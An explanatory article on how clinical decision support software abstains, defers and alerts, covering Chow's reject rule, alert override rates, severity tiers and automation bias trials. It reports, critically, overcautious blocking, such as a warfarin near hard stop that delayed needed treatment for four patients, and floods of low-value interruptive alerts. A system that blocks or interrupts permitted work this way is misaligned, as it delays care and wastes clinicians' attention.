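# How clinical decision support systems defer to clinicians, and what general AI assistants can learn from them

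## What it means for a clinical system to abstain, defer or alert

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician, or sometimes a patient, advice, warnings or classifications about a particular case. Hospitals use these systems to warn prescribers about drug interactions, identify patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and sort medical images into normal and abnormal. Some systems apply fixed rules that experts wrote, while others use statistical models or language models trained on large datasets.

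All clinical decision support systems make mistakes, and clinicians have little attention to spare. Designers therefore have to decide when the software answers, stays silent or interrupts, and when a person takes over the case. The same problem arises for general AI assistants, which anyone can use, usually with no clinician nearby. Medicine has tried many solutions and measured some of them in trials with patients.

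### Silence, abstention, deferral and alerts

A model might estimate how likely pneumonia is in a patient admitted with breathlessness. If nothing appears on the screen, the clinician cannot tell whether the estimate was low, the software failed to process the case, or it was not running at all. In an announced abstention, the system removes this doubt by displaying a message that no estimate is available for this patient.

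A system defers when it abstains and also hands the decision to a particular recipient, for instance by placing a scan on a radiologist's list. Many researchers use "abstain" and "defer" interchangeably, which does little harm when a clinician is already in charge of the patient, but the difference matters elsewhere. An assistant that tells a user to see a doctor has abstained, but it has deferred only if a doctor receives the case.

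Telling people that a model has abstained can also change what they do. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied selective prediction, which means showing a model's output only where it is judged reliable. Their software replaced each hidden estimate with the words "the model defers to you". Clinicians who read this message missed more diagnoses than they did without AI, although earlier simulations had assumed that clinicians behave the same way in both cases.

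A system can report something by adding an advisory note to the patient's record, where the clinician may or may not read it. It can also show an interruptive alert, which the clinician must respond to before going on. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that includes checks on unnecessary scans, divides these alerts into hard stops, which block the order, and soft stops, which let the physician continue after giving a reason. A clinician who dismisses an alert and proceeds as planned has overridden it. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many useless alerts.

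*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a count from one academic health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds per alert.

### Four choices in every design

Anyone designing a system that can abstain, defer or alert has to decide what triggers that behaviour, who receives the case, what that person sees, and what happens next.

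The trigger may be a simple rule, such as an alert when a patient with low potassium has just been prescribed the heart drug digoxin. It may be a score threshold at which the system changes what it does. It may also depend on the clinician's own action, as with a safety net, a check that alerts only when the clinician's decision appears to be a mistake. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for abstention. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model cannot separate the possible answers, perhaps because the deciding piece of information is missing. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data, such as an image from an unfamiliar camera. A design that handles ambiguity well may do nothing about novelty, since many models can return a confident score for inputs unlike their training data.

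Habit often determines who receives the case. One clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at a Boston hospital complained of alerts asking doctors to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line, a task the clinician thought nurses could handle. In the same interviews, clinicians accepted a prominent warning that blocked their work when the danger to the patient was serious, but wanted quieter flags for the rest. Committee members who approve alerts described pressure in the other direction, because hospitals worry more about a missed event than an unnecessary pop-up.

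One interviewee preferred alerts that open the corrected order on the spot to alerts that only collect a signature. The next step matters even more when a system defers, because someone must have the time and skill to decide the case.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the classic answer to how unsure a system should be before it hands a case over. Each kind of mistake and each referral is given a penalty, and the system chooses the option with the lowest average penalty.

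Suppose that missing a disease costs 50, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral to a specialist costs 0.5. The units are arbitrary; only the ratios matter. Write *p* for the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected costs are then:

- declare the patient normal: 50 × *p*
- flag the patient as diseased: 1 × (1 − *p*)
- refer: 0.5, whatever *p* is

Declaring "normal" has a lower expected loss than referring when 50*p* is less than 0.5, so when *p* is below 1%. Flagging has a lower expected loss than referring when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, so when *p* is above 50%. Cases between 1% and 50% go to the specialist. When *p* is 10%, for example, the expected loss is 5 for "normal", 0.9 for a flag and 0.5 for a referral.

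The referral band is lopsided because the two kinds of error carry unequal losses. Without the option to refer, the system would switch from "normal" to "flag" at 1 in 51, or about 2%, where the expected losses of the two choices are equal at roughly 0.98. Referral covers cases on both sides of that point. If the loss from a referral were above 0.98, the system would never refer. If it were only 0.1, the system would refer everything between 0.2% and 90%.

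Textbook versions usually assign a penalty of 1 to every mistake and a fixed penalty *c*, below 0.5, to rejecting a case. The system then answers only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that applying this rule doesn't require the exact probability, only whether it exceeds the threshold. If *c* is 0.2, the system gives the same answer whether the chance of disease is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

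The rule does need the probabilities to fall on the correct side of the thresholds. This depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model reports a 0.5% probability of illness for a group of patients of whom 3% are ill, the rule classifies them as normal at an expected loss of 1.5 each, three times that of a referral. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class as a remedy.

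Using a fixed penalty for every referral is also a simplification. The penalty has to account for the specialist's time and mistakes, and those mistakes vary from case to case and probably increase with workload. Methods that learn when to defer try to estimate the specialist's accuracy as well as the model's.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. A designer can nearly always raise accuracy by lowering coverage, so that the system answers only the easiest cases. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a system is useless in practice if it answers every case badly, or if it is accurate but answers almost no cases. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain therefore means little unless its coverage is reported too.

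*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to pick a point on this curve without using costs. A designer can fix the coverage and minimize errors, or fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as it allows. (Conformal prediction, which gives statistical guarantees on error, is closely related.) Fixing the coverage suits a clinic that knows how many cases its staff can review in a day. It also works with a model that can rank cases by reliability but can't assign them correct probabilities.

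The gain in accuracy from a given loss of coverage varies greatly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong. A rule based on uncertainty withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were errors. This reduced coverage only to 98.2% and lowered the error rate among the remaining answers from 3.4% to 2.2%. That is a good tradeoff, though 22 errors still went through without warning.

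*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 837 images of the digestive tract that shared one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images with other resolutions. Accuracy was 68% when the system answered every case. When it answered only the least uncertain quarter, accuracy rose to 85%. People would have had to review the other three quarters, some 4,400 images, and about one in seven of the system's answers would still have been wrong. When training and test images came from the same mix, the same type of model had reached 97% without abstaining. A threshold tuned on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how much work staff will have once the equipment changes.

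### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. A clinician looking at an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This value depends heavily on how common the condition is.

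Consider 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, and a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disease | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of 1,070 alerts, 80 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 7.5%. The healthy group is 99 times larger than the sick group, so even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more false alerts than true ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only to 9%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would bring it to 45%. With the original system and a prevalence of 10%, it would be 47%, which is one reason the same software can seem useful on a specialist ward and a nuisance elsewhere.

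A system with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. With the penalties used above, doing nothing for these 10,000 patients would give a total penalty of 5,000 (100 missed cases at 50 each). Using the system reduces the total to 1,990, from 20 missed cases at 50 each and 990 false alarms at 1 each. But that total assumes that clinicians act on every correct alert, and a clinician who has learned that 12 of every 13 alerts are false may not. A flagged patient about whom nothing else is known has a 7.5% chance of disease, well within the range where Chow's rule recommends referral. The alert is therefore a reason for someone to assess the patient, and software that presents it as a diagnosis overstates the evidence.

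The same arithmetic complicates the usual complaint about override rates. A clinician with perfect judgment would dismiss more than 92% of these alerts.

### What regulators expect of the clinician

Law in the United States and the European Union favours designs that leave the decision to a clinician. In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which exempted it from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains its current interpretation of that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document dated 29 January. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the earlier version had replaced the 2022 guidance.

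Software must meet four conditions to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments, and it must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. Notices about drug interactions can qualify. Alarms for sepsis or stroke do not, because the FDA doubts that anyone has time to check the reasoning in an emergency. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

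The fourth condition is meant to address automation bias, which the FDA describes as over-reliance on a suggestion from an automated system. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. To qualify for the exemption, software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but they may not do so if they spend only five seconds on each alert. In its guidance, the FDA says only that some developers "may need" to test usability.

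The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its human-oversight provision, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable the people in charge to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, but the article sets no measure of whether that awareness reduces the bias. Most AI medical devices, including decision support, are high-risk because an outside body has to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. An amendment to the Act, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postponed these duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

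## Medication alerts and why clinicians override them

Warnings about drug orders are among the oldest and most common forms of clinical decision support. They follow fixed rules, and almost all of them leave the decision with the prescriber. Prescribers override roughly four in five warnings about drug interactions. Many overrides are sound decisions, and sometimes a prescriber has to override an alert to follow its recommendation.

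### How a drug order becomes an alert

When a prescriber enters an order, the software compares the new drug with the patient's current drugs and recorded allergies. Hospitals usually buy the rules from a vendor, as a database that gives each problem combination a severity rating and a line of advice. An alert appears if the rating reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. For dose alerts, the software checks the ordered amount against a permitted range, which may depend on the patient's age or kidney function.

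Drug interaction databases are long, and their lists and severity ratings differ. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three of them on the same 130 prescriptions. One listed 766 interactions, about six per prescription, and rated 343 of them as major. Another listed 1,172 but rated only 64 as major.

In the database with 766 interactions, the recommendation was to monitor the patient in 66% of cases and to avoid the combination in only 4%. An alert during ordering makes sense if the order should change. If the advice is to monitor, the clinician follows it by placing the order and checking the patient later, but the software will typically log that as an override.

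Most rules also take little account of the individual patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had rated "very severe". Many were false because the software searched too wide a time window for conflicting drugs, or because it didn't use information such as the patient's QTc, a measurement that helps show whether certain drugs are affecting heart rhythm. One pairing of two types of anticoagulant (blood thinner) produced 49.8% of the alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that allergy warnings also often go off for reactions that were never life-threatening and for probable matches between drugs.

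Hospitals could prune these rules, but the fear of missed events that Khan and Schnipper's interviewees described makes committees reluctant to do so.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

In the newest meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), the pooled override rate for interaction alerts was 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reported a range of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, so nearly two decades of work on these systems have made little visible difference to override rates.

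Researchers agree far less on how many overrides are mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, but the alerts and the judges differed between studies. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported inappropriate overrides. Some of the underlying studies had clinicians judge each override against set criteria, while others did not report their method, so an average of such figures would mean very little.

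Studies that look at individual patients tend to find that prescribers were right to override alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, someone was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant. The paper also cites earlier research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate. With so few alerts worth acting on, even careful clinicians will override most of them.

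At the teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. This suggests that the same prescribers who dismissed most alerts were willing to change an order once someone had filtered out the false ones. It doesn't show that pharmacists are more persuasive than alerts, because they raised only the cases they thought worth raising.

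*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended", at 33%, followed by adjusting the dose as recommended, at 27.1%. Taken at face value, these reasons mean that most of these physicians were accepting the advice. But picking a reason from a menu is also a quick way to get past an alert, so it is weak evidence that anyone did the monitoring.

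### Whether sheer volume lowers attention

Alert fatigue might arise because clinicians have too much information to sort through at once, or because they gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

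Each additional reminder a clinician received per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the chance of accepting any one of them. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance.

These results are for care reminders. The evidence on drug alerts is weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. Almost a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats, and a clinician who had overridden the first alert overrode later ones 99.9% of the time.

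Ancker's team found little sign that clinicians tire of a particular alert over time. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study of alerts for recruiting patients into a clinical trial, responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

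The link between alert volume and overrides comes from comparing clinicians, who may differ in other ways. Van der Sijs and colleagues had found no relationship between alert volume and override rates across studies. The best support for a causal effect comes from a randomized trial outside prescribing, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which public health agencies sent clinicians messages by email, fax or text. Each extra message per week reduced the odds that clinicians remembered the content by 41%.

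Override rates alone cannot show whether alert fatigue is causing the overrides. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigued clinicians would be expected to dismiss all kinds of alerts at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall, which could mean that prescribers misjudged these alerts specifically. Showing fewer alerts would not correct that, but explaining the danger more clearly might. Ray's team proposes measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which few hospitals could do without reviewing cases by hand.

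### Sorting alerts by severity

One way to protect clinicians' attention is to make the dangerous alerts look different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one center displayed alerts differently according to severity. The two sites produced 71,350 alerts over a year.

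| | Tiered site | Untiered site |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The tiered site used hard stops for its most severe alerts, so prescribers could not proceed, and the 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence that the alerts persuaded them. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because acceptance at the tiered site was almost three times as high without a block. But the study compared two hospitals, and differences in staff or in the rest of the ordering software could explain part of the gap.

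*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 hospital study, found that clinicians responded very differently to each tier of alert. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, and warnings intercepted 54.2%. Reminders, the lowest tier, intercepted 0.99% (517 of 52,146). Moving an alert to the lowest tier was therefore almost the same as switching it off. That may be the right choice for a trivial problem, but a hospital that does this should not count the reminder as protection.

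Tiers also depend on severity ratings that differ between databases, so a combination that causes a hard stop in one hospital might produce a quiet note in another. And prescribers don't always respond to the ratings. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of outpatient prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others. They usually overrode an alert if the patient had taken the drug before.

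*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts that fired only when a genetic test had shown that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), which is far above the usual rates. They accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. Prescribers have reason to doubt a warning about a drug the patient has already taken without trouble, and stopping a familiar treatment is also harder than choosing another at the start.

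### A near hard stop for warfarin

If clinicians dismiss too many serious warnings, a hospital can make those warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this approach in a randomized trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, published in 2010. The trial focused on warnings against prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

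Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the design a "nearly hard stop." It blocks the order unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block by entering prevention of a type of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic, or could bypass the software by calling the pharmacist.

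The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new near hard stop alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs. The desired response, not reordering the flagged drug within ten minutes, occurred in 57.2% of 194 cases with the alert and 13.5% of 148 cases in the control group. Responses to a pharmacist's call after those ten minutes would not have counted, so the comparison may overstate the alert's advantage.

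The trial stopped about three weeks before its planned end. Four patients in the alert group had waited for treatment they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had caused harm.

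The ethics board had first objected to the study because its members thought the alert was so obviously beneficial that it would be wrong to withhold it from a control group. They let the trial proceed only with monitoring for harm, which revealed the delays.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, but 111 did. The near hard stop therefore prevented perhaps 85 additional orders, and it caused four known delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, but the main result measured orders, not bleeding. The trial does show that a block can create a new type of error. Clinicians can ignore a soft warning and still give the treatment they chose, but a patient whose order is blocked may get no treatment until someone intervenes.

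After the trial, the hospitals used an alert that prompts a pharmacist to call the prescriber, and the two decide whether to change the order. The software does not block the order. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still get both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It usually causes no symptoms at first, and doctors often miss it, although a routine blood test for the waste product creatinine can reveal it, so many hospitals in the United States and Britain introduced automatic alerts.

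Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. For half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. It offered to add acute kidney injury to the problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Clinicians could silence the alert for themselves for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. For the other patients, the software logged alerts without displaying them.

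The alerts changed clinicians' behavior only slightly. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in usual care had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alerts were therefore very unlikely to have reduced this risk by 20%, the threshold the researchers had set for a benefit large enough to justify the interruption.

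At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). The relative risk of death was 1.82, or 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31) after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients at the start.

This is hard to dismiss as chance. The p-value for the difference in deaths was 0.003. The death rate in usual care matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. The researchers had also added a test for differences between hospitals to their plan before alerts began at either site.

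But the researchers divided hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and they did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. Across the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died in each group, so a lower death rate with alerts at the other four hospitals offset the extra deaths at the two. The trial's totals imply death rates at those four of about 7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without, a difference well within the range of chance. Still, anyone who takes the extra deaths at two hospitals as proof that alerts kill would need a reason not to take the lower death rate at the other four as a hint that alerts save lives.

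The researchers did not find a mechanism either. The excess was not explained by dialysis, worsening kidney injury, extra fluids or the number of other alerts. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). The paper is a little inconsistent, since it calls the finding "hypothesis generating" but also states that "the assumption of minimal risk proved incorrect". The first description fits the evidence better. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they thought an alert could do hardly any harm, but the result is a good reason to test such alerts for it.

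Later evidence is less worrying but only slightly more encouraging. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Alerts were associated with more dialysis, though that finding had very low certainty. They were also associated with less worsening of kidney injury, mainly in studies that paired the alert with care recommendations.

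*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific alert in 5,060 patients. The alert appeared only for patients taking drugs that might harm the kidneys, and it named the drugs to reconsider. Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 25.3% in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths did not rise, but the trial covered four hospitals and used a different alert, so it was a weak test of the earlier result.

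### Removing alerts and what goes with them

The simplest ways to reduce alerts use information the hospital already has. Software can stop repeating a warning that the same clinician has already answered for the same patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy warnings about drugs that a patient has since tolerated. Clinicians may override somewhat fewer of the remaining alerts once irrelevant ones are switched off. In a before-and-after study cited by Ancker's team, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But the 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after hospitals had substantially reduced alerts.

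Machine learning can reduce alerts further. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of such systems, describes one that combined rules with a learned model and reduced monthly alerts from 1,613 to 158. Of the errors it flagged, 73% were real. Clinicians would surely prefer those alerts, but the system detected only 81% of all errors and gave no warning for the rest.

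*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and its alerts led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. The second figure appears to be a rate per alert. If so, the system led to only about 8% as many changes in total, a drop of more than 90%. Some of the lost changes may not have helped patients, but the totals don't show whether that is the case.

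The system also finds problems that the rules miss. At two Boston medical centers, 68.2% of its alerts were for orders that the existing software would not have flagged. It may therefore be safer to keep a small set of firm rules and add a learned model than to replace all the rules with the model.

Another kind of filter learns which alerts clinicians are likely to override and hides them. In one study in the same review, five models would have removed between 14% and 54% of alerts. These models learn from clinicians' past decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. If clinicians habitually dismiss an important warning, the filter will learn to hide it, and no one will have the chance to notice the mistake. Training on cases reviewed by experts would avoid this, but expert review is slow, and the disagreement over inappropriate overrides shows that reviewers would first need common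 criteria.

Hospitals know very little about the harm such cuts cause. Of the 44 studies in the 2025 meta-analysis, 18 reported on ways to reduce alert fatigue, and only five reported on any clinical outcomes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for both machine-learning suppression and severity tiers comes from single-site feasibility studies.

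### What patients have gained

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) includes only eight controlled studies of interaction alerts, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed their behaviour, but the harmful interactions they targeted did not become significantly rarer (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were very rare in both groups and did not differ significantly.

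*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, is more favourable. Nearly all of its studies reported better prescribing, and most that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. But it covers more kinds of alert, including warnings about laboratory results and doses, and it counts favourable studies, whereas Holbrook's team pooled the effects. Its most convincing case is a study of dose adjustment for patients with poor kidney function, in which the software had a relevant fact about the patient and could recommend a specific change to the order. Holbrook's result is the better guide to interaction alerts as hospitals usually run them.

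An interruption is easiest to justify under the conditions of that kidney-dosing study, and when the prescriber is choosing a drug for the first time. Hospitals can use alert tiers to reserve interruptions for such cases, provided that someone has checked the vendor's ratings against the hospital's own patients. If an alert blocks the order entirely, the hospital also needs a pharmacist or another qualified person who can release it quickly, because a patient may need the drug that night.

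## Experiments on clinicians who follow wrong advice

Prescribers dismiss most medication alerts, but clinicians can also trust software too much, which is called automation bias. Hospital records rarely reveal this bias, because a doctor who agrees with the software may have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers therefore study it in experiments where they know the right answer and which advice is wrong.

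### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

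| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, but experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the 11 members of the inexperienced group had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months.

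Dratsch's team compared readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, but did not compare either with readings made without AI. The scores of about 80% therefore include any help from correct suggestions, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy, relative to working alone, by less than the table implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of this research, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a deployed product would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. At that error rate, the inexperienced readers' figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and readers responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, it would be about 77%. They might catch a smaller share of the wrong suggestions, though, because people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

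*Automation bias in action*, a newer study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI product and also measured how well readers did without it. The study tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the results in July 2026. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers that it had failed to mark. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

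The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark on these images as reassurance, even though the software had not declared them normal. They also looked at these images slightly less intently, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47, but this small difference probably explains little of the lost sensitivity.

By contrast, readers did better with the software on normal images that it had wrongly marked, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One normal mammogram carried three marks with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The researchers advise vendors to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks.

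That advice suits experienced readers better than beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as clear when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear either way. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

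### Wrong diagnoses from biased models and a chatbot

A full case history gives a clinician more to reason with than a single image does. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment on diagnosis from such histories. The University of Michigan researchers ran it before their work on withheld predictions. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians across 13 US states read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

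Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They assessed six others with AI estimates, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without explanations, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. At those rates, AI estimates would improve average accuracy only if fewer than about one in five were biased.

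Later work extended the question to language models, which clinicians can consult when they choose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticizing AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

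Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which the flawed set gave sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

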